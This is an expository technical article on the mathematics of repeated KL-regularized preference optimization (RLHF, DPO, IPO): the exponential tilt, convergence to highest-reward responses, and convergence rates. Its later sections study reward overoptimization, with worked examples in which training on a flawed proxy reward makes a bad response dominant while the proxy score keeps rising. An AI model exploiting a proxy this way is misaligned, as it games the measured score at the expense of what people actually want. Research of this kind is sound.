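# What repeated rounds of KL-regularized preference optimization converge to

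## One round of KL-regularized preference optimization, and what it means for many rounds to converge

Preference optimization trains a language model to make the responses that people prefer more probable. Its two best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Both penalize the model for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the model before this training. The usual measure of distance from the reference policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, hence "KL-regularized".

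Many developers run the procedure more than once. The newly trained model generates responses, people or other models label them, and training starts again, often with the new model as the reference. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such loops as increasingly common and their long-run consequences as poorly understood. The loop might converge to the highest-scoring responses, to a mixture of responses that no other policy beats, or to the distribution of some body of data. It might also never converge. Which of these happens depends on what a single round does, and a single round has an exact solution.

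### Policies, labels and rewards

A policy π gives the probability π(y) that the model answers a given prompt with the text y. The formulas omit the prompt because the mathematics applies to each prompt separately. The base model, π_0, is the policy before the first round. Each round's reference policy, π_ref, is the policy from which that round's KL penalty measures distance.

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater chose. In RLHF, developers condense many such labels into a reward model, a second network that assigns each response a number r(y). The bridge from labels to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

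P(y beats y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, raters are equally likely to choose either one. When the rewards differ by ln 3, about 1.1, raters choose the response with the higher reward 75% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the r that makes the recorded labels most probable.

The KL divergence of a policy from its reference is

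KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The KL divergence is zero when the new policy and the reference agree, and positive otherwise. If the reference splits its probability 50/50 between two responses and the new policy splits it 75/25, the divergence is about 0.13. It is infinite if the new policy gives any probability to a response that the reference never produces.

### The exponential tilt

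One round looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(y)] − (1/η) KL(π || π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from π. The step size η governs how far the round may move: a large η makes the penalty cheap. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for having a penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

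The solution takes a few lines. Multiplying the objective by η does not move its maximum, and writing out the KL divergence as a sum gives

Σ_y π(y) [ηr(y) − log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Since ηr(y) is the logarithm of exp(ηr(y)), the two terms in the bracket combine, and the sum becomes

−Σ_y π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(ηr(y)))].

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and let

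π_new(y) = π_ref(y) exp(ηr(y)) / Z.

The objective is then −KL(π || π_new) + log Z. Z depends on the reference and the rewards but not on π, so maximizing the objective means minimizing the KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_new. The round therefore has exactly one solution, π_new. We get it by multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(η × score) and renormalizing, an update called the exponential tilt.

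Suppose the reference gives response A a probability of 10% and response B 90%, A's reward is higher by ln 3, and η = 1. The tilt triples the odds of A against B from 1:9 to 3:9, so A's probability rises to 25%. A is still less likely than B, despite its higher reward, because the reference favored B so strongly. If the reference had given A zero probability, A would have stayed at zero whatever its reward. Adding the same constant to both rewards would not have changed the result. As η shrinks towards zero, the solution returns to the reference, and as η grows, it concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those with nonzero probability under the reference. An exact round can never lower the expected reward, because the reference is itself a candidate solution with zero penalty.

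All of this assumes that π can be any distribution. A real network can represent only some distributions and is trained on finitely many samples, and nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over all possible texts. RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning to approximate the tilted distribution.

### DPO and IPO as tilts

DPO arrives at the same policy with no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the tilt to express the reward through the policy:

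r(y) = (1/η) log(π_new(y)/π_ref(y)) + (1/η) log Z.

The awkward term log Z is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only reward differences, so it cancels:

P(y beats y') = σ[(1/η) log(π_new(y)/π_ref(y)) − (1/η) log(π_new(y')/π_ref(y'))].

Only the policy and the reference remain on the right-hand side. DPO substitutes the trainable policy for π_new and maximizes the likelihood of the recorded labels by minimizing the average of −log σ[…], where y is the chosen response and y' is the rejected one. If there are enough labels and they follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward r, the minimizer is again π_ref exp(ηr)/Z. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents this closed form as the key idea of the method.

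*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when the Bradley–Terry assumption fails and no reward function reproduces people's preferences, provided that some finite reward function fits them best. Both methods then tilt the reference policy by that best-fitting reward function. However, the best fit can change with the choice of pairs for comparison, which does not happen under a true Bradley–Terry model.

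The proviso that the best fit is finite fails when every label favours y over y'. The best-fitting reward gap is then infinite, and the DPO solution gives y' zero probability at any η, so the penalty no longer works. Unanimous labels are common in small samples. If raters prefer y only 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favour it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained policies over three responses on a dataset with one comparison per pair, in which one response won both of its comparisons. DPO put all its probability on that response at every penalty weight they tried. They suggest that RLHF suffers less in practice because a reward network tends to underfit, which keeps its rewards finite.

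Their remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO), which scores a response by how often it wins instead of by a reward. Let P be the preference matrix, whose entry P_ij is the probability that response i beats response j, and let μ be the sampling distribution, from which the responses for comparison come. The score of response i is its average chance of beating a response drawn from μ, which is the i-th entry of the product Pμ. Putting this score in the place of the reward, the derivation above goes through unchanged and gives

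π_new ∝ π_ref × exp(ηPμ).

In practice, IPO trains on labelled pairs with a squared loss that pushes the log-ratio of the chosen to the rejected response, relative to the reference, towards η/2.

Suppose there are two responses, the reference and sampling distributions are both uniform, and raters always prefer the first response to the second. The first response scores 3/4, because it ties against itself half the time and wins otherwise, and the second scores 1/4. IPO gives the first response probability σ(η/2), which is about 62% at η = 1, while DPO would give it 100%. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, one round of IPO can multiply the odds between two responses by at most e^η.

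However, the solution depends on the sampler μ even when the Bradley–Terry model holds. It may also not be unique if μ never produces some of the responses that the reference covers. For example, if the reference covers three responses and μ only two, the training loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but doesn't constrain the probability of the third, so infinitely many policies minimize the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues recover a unique solution by requiring μ and the reference to cover the same responses, and by searching only among policies that cover them too.

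### A common notation

Notation varies between papers, and the same symbol stands for a quantity in one paper and for its inverse in another. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses η for the KL penalty weight, while *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses τ. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) needs two constants because its method limits the size of each step and separately penalizes distance from a fixed policy. From here on, η always means the step size, and the KL penalty has weight 1/η.

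| Work | Symbol in the work | Meaning in the common notation |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* | β | 1/η |
| Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues; Calandriello and colleagues | τ | 1/η |
| Chen and colleagues | β | η |
| Xiong and colleagues | η | 1/η |
| Munos and colleagues | η_t | η, which may change from round to round |
| Munos and colleagues | τ | weight of the penalty towards the unchanging policy |
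| Munos and colleagues | μ | the unchanging policy itself, not the sampling distribution |

### What it means for the rounds to converge

A round is one full cycle of sampling, labelling and training against one reference policy. A fixed point is a policy that a round leaves unchanged. In the example with A and B, suppose that each round uses the policy from the previous round as its reference. Every round then triples the odds of A, so the only fixed points are "always A" and "always B". "Always B" is a fixed point even though B is the worse response, because a tilt cannot raise a probability of zero. But if A has even a one-in-a-thousand chance, the rounds move the policy away from "always B". Showing that a policy is a fixed point therefore does not show that the rounds converge to it.

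Convergence can refer to the last iterate or the average iterate. The last iterate is the policy after the final round. The average iterate is the mixture of the policies from all rounds, which one samples by picking a round at random and using its policy. If successive policies play pure rock, pure paper and pure scissors in a repeating cycle, the last iterate never settles, but the average iterate approaches playing each move one third of the time. Theorems about games often concern the average iterate. Developers normally keep only the last policy, and Munos and colleagues point out that using the mixture means storing the past policies too, which is inconvenient for language models.

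What counts as a good end point is clear with a reward function but less so with only preferences, where the standard approach is to define a preference game. Two players each pick a policy, each policy produces a response, and a player's payoff is the probability that raters prefer its response. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, and the minimax theorem guarantees that at least one exists. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and there are no other responses, the equilibrium policy always answers A, rather than answering A 60% of the time.

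In that example A is also the Condorcet winner, meaning a response that beats every other response in pairwise comparison. When there is a Condorcet winner, always producing it is the Nash equilibrium, but a single round may not make it the most likely response. Suppose A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time. Under uniform sampling A's average score is 0.57 and B's is 0.60, because B beats C so often. IPO with a uniform reference will then make B the most likely response. Chen and colleagues prove that for every fixed sampling distribution there are preferences under which IPO fails to make the Condorcet winner the most likely response. They also prove that some sampling distribution adapted to the preferences does make it the most likely. In the example, drawing the comparisons mostly from A is enough.

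There may be no Condorcet winner. In rock-paper-scissors each response loses to another, and the equilibrium mixes all three equally. Real groups of raters can produce such cycles even if each rater is consistent. Munos and colleagues imagine three types of people, each with a firm preference about one pair of responses and indifferent between most pairs. Together they prefer the second response to the first, the first to the third, and the third to the second. With equal numbers of each type, the equilibrium is one third of each response. If the first type makes up 30% of the population and the others 35% each, the equilibrium shifts only slightly, to 35%, 35% and 30%. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the same population gives the first response a slightly higher reward than the rest, and maximizing that reward without a penalty produces the first response every time. A small change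 in the population in the other direction switches the output entirely to the second response.

### Four choices, and the two basic reference rules

Training loops that share the tilt still differ in the source of their signal, which can be a fixed reward function, a reward model that developers retrain as new labels arrive, direct comparisons, human demonstrations, or scores from the model itself. They also differ in which policy serves as the reference, and in whether the current policy, an older one, or a mixture generates the responses for labelling. Finally, they differ in how exactly they solve each round. An approximate solution leaves an error in the policy, and if that policy becomes the next reference, the next round starts with that error.

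The choice of reference policy has the largest effect on where the rounds converge. In the earlier example, A starts at 10%, with a reward advantage of ln 3 and η = 1. If the base model remains the reference, the first exact round raises A to 25%, and every later one gives the same result because it solves the same problem. Further rounds then help only if new labels improve the reward estimate or more training brings the policy closer to the solution. If each round instead uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the tilts multiply, and A rises to 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 96% over the first five rounds.

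Xiong and colleagues describe the two rules as aiming at different objectives. Keeping the reference fixed targets the regularized optimum, the best trade-off between reward and distance from the base model. Resetting the reference targets the unregularized optimum, the highest reward with no penalty. They connect resetting with mirror descent, an optimization method that keeps each step close to the previous iterate but doesn't limit the total distance traveled. The step size η therefore determines where the policy ends up under a fixed reference, but under a reset one it determines only how fast the policy approaches the unregularized optimum, as long as the reward is fixed and the rounds are exact. Rules that blend the base model with the last policy lie in between. Xiong and colleagues see a practical trade-off in which a fixed reference protects against overfitting and forgetting on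 tasks outside the training domain, while resetting allows better performance inside it.

For pairwise preferences the same contrast needs the language of games. Suppose that the current policy supplies the responses for comparison, so that μ is π itself. With the base model as the fixed reference, an IPO round leaves a policy unchanged exactly when

π ∝ π_0 × exp(ηPπ).

Calandriello and colleagues show that this policy is the Nash equilibrium of a regularized preference game, in which each player incurs a KL penalty for diverging from the base model. Under the reset rule, this penalty disappears, and the natural target is an equilibrium of the original preference game. Unlike the highest-reward response, that equilibrium may be a mixture of responses, and a policy can cycle around it without ever reaching it.

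## Exact rounds on one fixed reward: convergence to the highest-scoring responses

Suppose that every round uses the same reward function, takes the previous round's policy as its reference, and is solved exactly. The policy after any number of rounds then has a closed-form expression, from which we can derive the limit, the speed of convergence and the size of each round's improvement.

### How the rounds add up

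Let π_t be the policy after t rounds. The first tilt gives π_1 ∝ π_0 exp(ηr). The second applies the same factor to π_1, so π_2 ∝ π_1 exp(ηr) ∝ π_0 exp(2ηr). The normalizing constants are the same for every response and drop out. By induction,

π_t ∝ π_0 × exp(tηr).

A single round from the base model with step size tη would produce the same policy. Since the penalty weight is the reciprocal of the step size, t rounds with resets are equivalent to one round with a penalty t times weaker. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the same equivalence in an appendix. In that paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the reward model's score, but the true reward was higher with resets. The exact solutions are identical, so they cannot explain this difference.

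The policy after t rounds depends on t and η only through their product, tη. Making the penalty ten times stronger (η = 0.1 instead of η = 1) and running ten rounds instead of one therefore gives the same policy. In physics, a distribution of this form is called a Gibbs distribution, with temperature 1/(tη). Each round lowers the temperature, a process called annealing, so differences in reward have a larger effect on the policy.

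*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes one round as a generalized Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(ηr) in place of the likelihood. Repeating the round t times on the same reward counts the same evidence t times, so the posterior becomes more concentrated without any new information.

If the reward differs from round to round, the exponents still add. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains models that answer questions about images on easy, then medium, then hard preference pairs, and resets the reference after each stage. It derives a final policy proportional to π_0 exp(η(r_1 + r_2 + r_3)), where r_1, r_2 and r_3 are the rewards implied by the three stages. The sum is the same in any order, so if the rewards were fixed in advance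 and each stage were solved exactly, training from hard to easy would end at the same policy. Any benefit of the easy-to-hard order must then come from inexact optimization.

### Mirror descent and its use in reinforcement learning

An ordinary gradient step maximizes a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty on the squared distance from the current point. Mirror descent, which Nemirovski and Yudin developed in the early 1980s, allows other measures of distance. With the KL divergence as the distance between probability distributions, the step becomes the exponential tilt. The expected reward, Σ_y π(y)r(y), is linear in the probabilities, and its gradient is the list of rewards. The linear approximation is therefore exact, and the gradient is the same in every round.

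*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the precedents in reinforcement learning, including the natural policy gradient, which Kakade proposed in 2001. Suppose a policy stores one adjustable number, a logit, for each response, and probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. An ordinary policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to the response's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The logit of a response with probability 0.001 therefore barely moves, even if its reward is high. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by the change in the distribution instead of the change in the logits, which cancels the probability factor. Each logit then rises by η times the response's reward, up to a constant shared by all responses, so the update is the same tilt as before.

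The other close precedent is policy mirror descent, which Shani, Efroni and Mannor, among others, analyzed for problems with long sequences of decisions. In those problems, an action's value depends on the policy's later actions, so the scores change as the policy improves. Here, a language model's whole response to a prompt counts as one action with a fixed reward r, so the exponent after t rounds is tηr.

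### The limit: the base model restricted to the reward modes

The reward modes are the responses that share the highest reward, r_max. Each round multiplies the odds of any other response y against a mode by exp(−η(r_max − r(y))), which is less than one, so these odds shrink to zero. The odds between two modes don't change at all. The limit is therefore

π_∞(y) = π_0(y)/π_0(modes) if y is a mode, and 0 otherwise,

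where π_0(modes) is the total probability that the base model gives to the modes. One could sample from the same distribution without any training, by drawing from the base model and discarding every response that is not a mode.

How much variety survives depends on how many responses tie for the highest reward. For math problems, Xiong and colleagues consider a reward of 1 when the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, so all correct solutions tie. If the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, five rounds at η = 1 raise this to 94%. In the limit, every solution is correct, and the correct solutions keep their relative frequencies from the base model. A learned reward model, by contrast, outputs real numbers that almost never tie exactly, so the limit is usually a single response per prompt, even if its reward is only slightly higher than the next. The KL penalty exists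 partly to prevent this collapse, but it fails to do so after enough resets.

The distance from the base model stays finite. On every mode the ratio π_∞(y)/π_0(y) equals 1/π_0(modes), so

KL(π_∞ || π_0) = −log π_0(modes).

During training the divergence rises towards this value and never exceeds it, but the value can be very large. If the only best response is 100 tokens long, and the base model would produce each token with probability 50%, the divergence tends to 100 × ln 2, or about 69. If the base model gives the best response zero probability, training converges to the best responses that the base model can produce.

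### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 1.2, and η = 1.

| Rounds | First response (reward 0) | Second response (reward 1) | Third response (reward 1.2) | Expected reward | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
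| 3 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.64 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.19 | 2.13 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.20 | 2.30 |

The first response was the most probable under the base model, but its probability is close to zero after five rounds. The second response's probability more than doubles before it falls, and it takes much longer to approach zero. A response becomes more probable in a round if its factor exp(ηr(y)) exceeds the average factor under the current policy. That average rises as the policy improves. A reward of 1 gives a factor well above the average at the start and slightly below it from the fourth round on.

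Each round changes the log-odds between two responses by η times their reward difference. The third response's log-odds against the first rise by 1.2 per round, and its odds reach 99 to 1 in the sixth round. Its log-odds against the second rise by 0.2 per round, so reaching the same odds takes 27 rounds. Halving a reward difference doubles the number of rounds needed for a given change in the odds. After a handful of rounds, the policy is therefore typically spread over several good responses, even though it converges to a single one. If the third response's reward were 1, the limit would instead put probability two thirds on the second response and one third on the third. An error of 0.2 in a learned reward can therefore change the policy that the rounds converge to.

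The example also shows why a small KL divergence in each round doesn't keep the policy close to the base model. As Li, Yan and colleagues point out, the penalty starts again from zero after each reset of the reference. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, limits the KL divergence of an exact round from its reference to η²R²/8, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest reward. With R = 1.2 and η = 0.1, the bound is 0.0018. Fifty such rounds produce the policy in the row for five rounds. Their individual divergences sum to at most 0.09, but the final policy's KL divergence from the base model is 1.26. At η = 0.01, reaching the same policy takes 500 rounds, and the sum is at most 0.009. Monitoring only each round's divergence from its own reference would show almost no movement.

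### How much each round improves on the last

The tilt determines exactly how much a round raises the expected reward. Write π_old for the reference and π_new for the result. Taking logarithms of the tilt gives

log(π_new(y)/π_old(y)) = ηr(y) − log Z.

Average both sides over responses from π_new, and the left side becomes KL(π_new || π_old). Average them over responses from π_old instead, and it becomes −KL(π_old || π_new). Subtracting the second equation from the first removes log Z, and dividing by η leaves

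E_new[r] − E_old[r] = (1/η) [KL(π_new || π_old) + KL(π_old || π_new)].

Both divergences are positive unless the two policies are identical. The expected reward for each prompt therefore rises in every round until the policy stops changing. In the first round of the example, the divergences are 0.143 and 0.135, and their sum, 0.278, is the gain in expected reward from 0.320 to 0.598.

Like the average reward, the probability of scoring above any given threshold cannot fall in an exact round, because the tilt's factor increases with the reward. In particular, the reward modes never lose probability, which Huang and colleagues prove as a separate lemma. Approximate rounds lack this guarantee.

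For a small step size η, each round raises the expected reward by about η times the variance of the reward under the current policy. This variance is low when the policy has nearly converged, but it is also low when the policy almost always gives the same mediocre answer and only very rarely a better one. A nearly flat reward curve is therefore weak evidence that the rounds are close to their limit.

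### How fast the rounds converge

The equivalence with a single round gives a short proof of the convergence rate. The policy π_t maximizes the expected reward minus KL(π || π_0)/(tη), so it does at least as well on that objective as the limit π_∞. The limit has expected reward r_max and divergence −log π_0(modes). The penalty on π_t cannot be negative, so leaving it out preserves the inequality, and

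r_max − E_{π_t}[r] ≤ log(1/π_0(modes)) / (ηt).

To cover many prompts at once, Huang and colleagues define a coverage constant C_base, which is the average over prompts of 1/π_0(modes). For a single prompt this is the expected number of samples from the base model until a best response appears, so a smaller constant means better coverage. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and the expected shortfall over all prompts is therefore at most

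log(C_base) / (ηt).

The last step can be quite loose when prompts differ in difficulty. If the base model finds a best response half the time on one prompt and once in a thousand attempts on another, the average logarithm is 3.8, but log(C_base) is 6.2.

Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall after each round is at most 1/η times the increase in log π(modes) during that round. Over the whole of training, log π(modes) can rise by at most log(1/π_0(modes)), so the shortfalls sum to at most log(1/π_0(modes))/η. The shortfall must eventually shrink faster than 1/t, since the sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite.

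In the three-response example, the bound is 0.46 after five rounds, while the true shortfall is 0.10. After 20 rounds, the bound is 0.12 and the shortfall is 0.007. The bound is loose here because a fixed gap between the best and second-best rewards eventually makes the shortfall shrink exponentially. The bound doesn't require such a gap, which makes it useful for language models, where a vast number of possible responses have nearly equal rewards.

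The bound depends only mildly on the base model because it contains the logarithm of the probability of a best response. If that probability is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the guaranteed number of rounds only doubles. But the bound counts exact rounds, not samples, and a real training run usually has to generate a one-in-a-million response before it can reinforce it.

### A claim that the rounds stop earlier

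Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, reach a different conclusion about the end point. In an appendix they analyze iterative DPO under the same conditions, with Bradley–Terry preferences, exact solutions and a reset after each round. They define a target policy π* ∝ exp(r) and state that every round brings the policy closer to it:

KL(π* || π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π* || π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} || π_t).

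If this held, the rounds would converge to a policy that still produces worse responses. If two responses have rewards that differ by ln 3, the target gives the better one a probability of only 75%.

The product formula contradicts this. With a uniform base model over those two responses and η = 1, the first round gives 75/25, which is π*, so the distance to the target is zero. The second round gives 90/10 and the third 96/4, so the distance rises to 0.09 and then to 0.30. The claimed inequality would require the second-round distance of 0.09 to be at most −0.07.

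The algebra in the appendix is correct up to its last step, where it arrives at the exact equation

KL(π* || π_{t+1}) = KL(π* || π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} || π_t) − η(E_{π*}[r] − E_{π_{t+1}}[r]).

Li, Zhang and colleagues then drop the final term, assuming that π* maximizes the expected reward. But π* is proportional to exp(r), and such a policy maximizes the expected reward only if all rewards are equal. Otherwise, it maximizes the expected reward minus a KL penalty of weight 1 towards the uniform distribution, and a policy more concentrated on high-reward responses has a higher expected reward. Once the trained policy's expected reward exceeds that of π*, the dropped term changes sign and can outweigh the others.

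With a non-uniform base model, the rounds generally never produce π* exactly. In the three-response example, the distance to π* falls from 0.76 to 0.26, 0.04 and 0.03 over the first three rounds. It rises to 0.12 in the fourth and then grows without bound, because π* gives probability to responses whose probability the rounds drive toward zero. A run of two or three rounds could therefore look like convergence to π*.

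The argument works if the target is the limit policy π_∞ instead of π*. The limit policy does maximize expected reward among the policies that the base model can reach, so the final term can be dropped. The distance to the target is then −log π_t(modes), which falls to zero. The policy π* is the end point of a different procedure, in which the reference stays uniform and η = 1. Li, Zhang and colleagues also prove a contraction for SPIN, a method that learns from demonstrations, and that proof does not need the faulty assumption. SPIN's implied score is the log-ratio between the demonstrators' distribution and the current policy, so it flattens out as the two approach each other, whereas a fixed reward favors the same responses in every round.

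## Rounds on an imperfect reward model, fixed or retrained

Developers do not have access to the true reward R, which people would assign after careful thought. They train instead on a proxy reward r, usually a reward model fitted to a limited set of labels. The rounds never use R, so the results for a fixed reward apply to r. With resets, exact rounds converge to the responses with the highest proxy reward, however low their true reward is.

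### How the true reward changes along the path

Write s = tη for the total step size so far, so that the policy is π_s ∝ π_0 exp(sr). Differentiating its logarithm with respect to s gives r(y) − E[r]. Multiplying by π_s(y)R(y) and summing over all responses gives the rate of change of the true reward:

d/ds E[R] = E[R r] − E[R] E[r] = Cov(R, r),

where the averages and the covariance are under the current policy π_s. The true reward rises while this covariance is positive and falls while it is negative. If the proxy were perfect, the covariance would be the variance of the reward, which is never negative.

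Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive the same condition for a method that involves no training. The method draws several responses from the base model and picks one with a probability that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. They call the point where the covariance reaches zero the hacking threshold. Beyond it, the true reward declines.

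Each round takes a step of length η, and the true reward changes by the integral of the covariance over that step. If the step is large, the true reward can therefore fall even when the covariance is positive at the start.

### An example in which the proxy overrates a rare response

Suppose the base model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001 to three responses. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The proxy is right about the first two responses but gives the third, which is the worst, the highest reward.

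| tη | Second response (good) | Third response (bad) | Proxy reward | True reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 2.84 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 1.22 | 0.26 | −0.38 |
| 4.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.43 | 0 | −0.48 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 1.56 | −0.19 | −0.48 |
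| 8 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 | −0.94 | −0.06 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at about 0.49 and turns negative once tη exceeds ln 99, or about 4.6, when the third response becomes more likely than the second. The proxy reward rises throughout, so the training curve doesn't show where the true reward peaks.

Tests on the base model's responses would not have revealed the problem either. Under the base model, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.95. A sample of 500 responses has a 61% chance of not containing the third response, and on such a sample the proxy and the true reward agree perfectly. But the covariance under the current policy is what matters, and training makes the third response common.

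Researchers call this rise and fall overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton with introducing the standard way of studying it. A large "gold" reward model replaces people in labeling the data for smaller proxy models, so researchers can measure the true reward throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger proxy models and more labels reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

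A reward model that is wrong about only a small share of responses can still lead optimization to lower the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues scored 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward only among the responses with the highest proxy scores. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, picking the response with the highest proxy score from a large enough sample lowered the true reward.

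The expected true reward can change direction more than once along the path, although Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that it has at most one turning point. Take four responses with proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, and base probabilities of about 0.9, 0.099, 0.001 and one in ten million. Along the path, the expected true reward rises to 0.62, falls to 0.17 and then climbs towards 1. For the exponential tilt, the theorem holds if the responses' true reward changes direction at most once as their proxy reward increases. Without a condition like this, a first decline in expected true reward does not prove that further rounds will lower it further.

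### Retraining the reward model in every round

The exponents still add when developers retrain the reward model on new labels in each round. If r_k is the reward model of round k, the policy after t rounds with resets is

π_t ∝ π_0 × exp(η(r_1 + … + r_t)).

Running t rounds with a different reward model in each gives the same result as running t rounds on the average of all t models. Write each model as r_k = R + b + e_k, where b is an error that every model shares and e_k is an independent error with mean zero. The exponent of the final policy then contains tη(R + b) plus η times the sum of the independent errors. The tη(R + b) term grows in proportion to t, but the sum of the independent errors typically grows only in proportion to √t.

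Suppose the base model is equally likely to produce two responses, one of which is better by 0.2, and each reward model estimates this difference with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. A single reward model has a 42% chance of ranking the worse response higher, and if it does, repeated rounds with that model converge to the worse response. If each round uses a new reward model instead, the chance that the policy favors the worse response falls to 16% after 25 rounds and 2% after 100.

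This benefit depends on resetting the reference. If the base model remains the reference, the exact solution of round t is π_0 exp(ηr_t). This depends only on the latest reward model, so the chance of a wrong ranking stays at 42%. Developers can still average out errors by training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far.

Retraining does not average out the shared error b, so the rounds converge to the response with the highest R + b, just as they would with a fixed reward model containing the same error. In the three-response example, retraining would not change the path if every new reward model overrated the third response by 3.

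The convergence bound for a fixed reward extends to this case. Applying it to the average reward model and then accounting for that model's errors gives

R_max − E_{π_t}[R] ≤ log(1/π_0(modes))/(ηt) + 2 max_y |ē_t(y)|,

where the modes are now the responses with the highest true reward and ē_t is the average of all errors up to round t, including b. The first term vanishes as t grows, but the second vanishes only if the errors cancel for every response.

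### The reinforcement-learning result behind the averaging

Vieillard, Scherrer and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, established this kind of averaging for problems with long sequences of decisions. There, an algorithm estimates each action's q-value, which is the total future reward expected after taking it, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. If every policy update has a KL penalty towards the previous policy, the policy is a tilt by the sum of all past estimates. They proved that after k rounds, the shortfall from the best possible q-values is at most

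(2/(1−γ)) × max |(ε_1 + … + ε_k)/k| + C/k,

where ε_j is the error in round j's estimates, the maximum runs over situations and actions, and C does not depend on k. Without the KL penalty, the standard bound contains a discounted sum of the sizes of the errors, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. With the penalty, the policy converges to the optimal one if each error has mean zero given the earlier errors. The cost is slower progress when there are no errors. The corresponding term shrinks in proportion to 1/k instead of exponentially.

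Vieillard and colleagues also consider adding an entropy bonus, which acts as a penalty for moving away from a fixed uniform policy. The weights on older estimates then shrink geometrically, by a factor of β per round, so the average effectively covers only recent estimates. If the errors are independent and have equal variance, the variance of the averaged error is at most 1 − β times that of a single error, but it does not fall to zero with more rounds.

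Their analysis assumes that each policy update is exact, which they consider unrealistic for neural networks, and it does not explain how to keep estimation errors small. In experiments on the balancing task Cartpole and the Atari game Asterix, adding KL regularization improved the algorithm's performance over a wide range of settings, although too strong a penalty sometimes reduced it.

Davey, Shilova and colleagues (2025), in *StaQ*, removed the error in the policy update by storing past estimates and calculating the tilt directly. They kept only the last M estimates to limit memory, and proved that the averaging still holds apart from terms that shrink exponentially with M. On a set of simplified Atari games, performance improved with M up to a point and then matched the version that stores every estimate. These results support the averaging argument in small problems with few actions,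 but they do not show that the errors of successive language reward models cancel.

### Why reward models share errors

Reward models from different rounds often start from the same pretrained network, so they can be wrong about the same responses. They can also share gaps in their training data. If that data came from the base model, it includes few responses like those a later policy produces, and the reward model's errors on such responses can be large. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that because of this mismatch, standard RLHF may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited training data. Its method reweights the existing labels by how likely the current policy is to produce each response and retrains the reward model. This led to a higher final reward with no new labels, while the standard procedure stagnated. However,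 reweighting cannot help with responses that are missing from the data.

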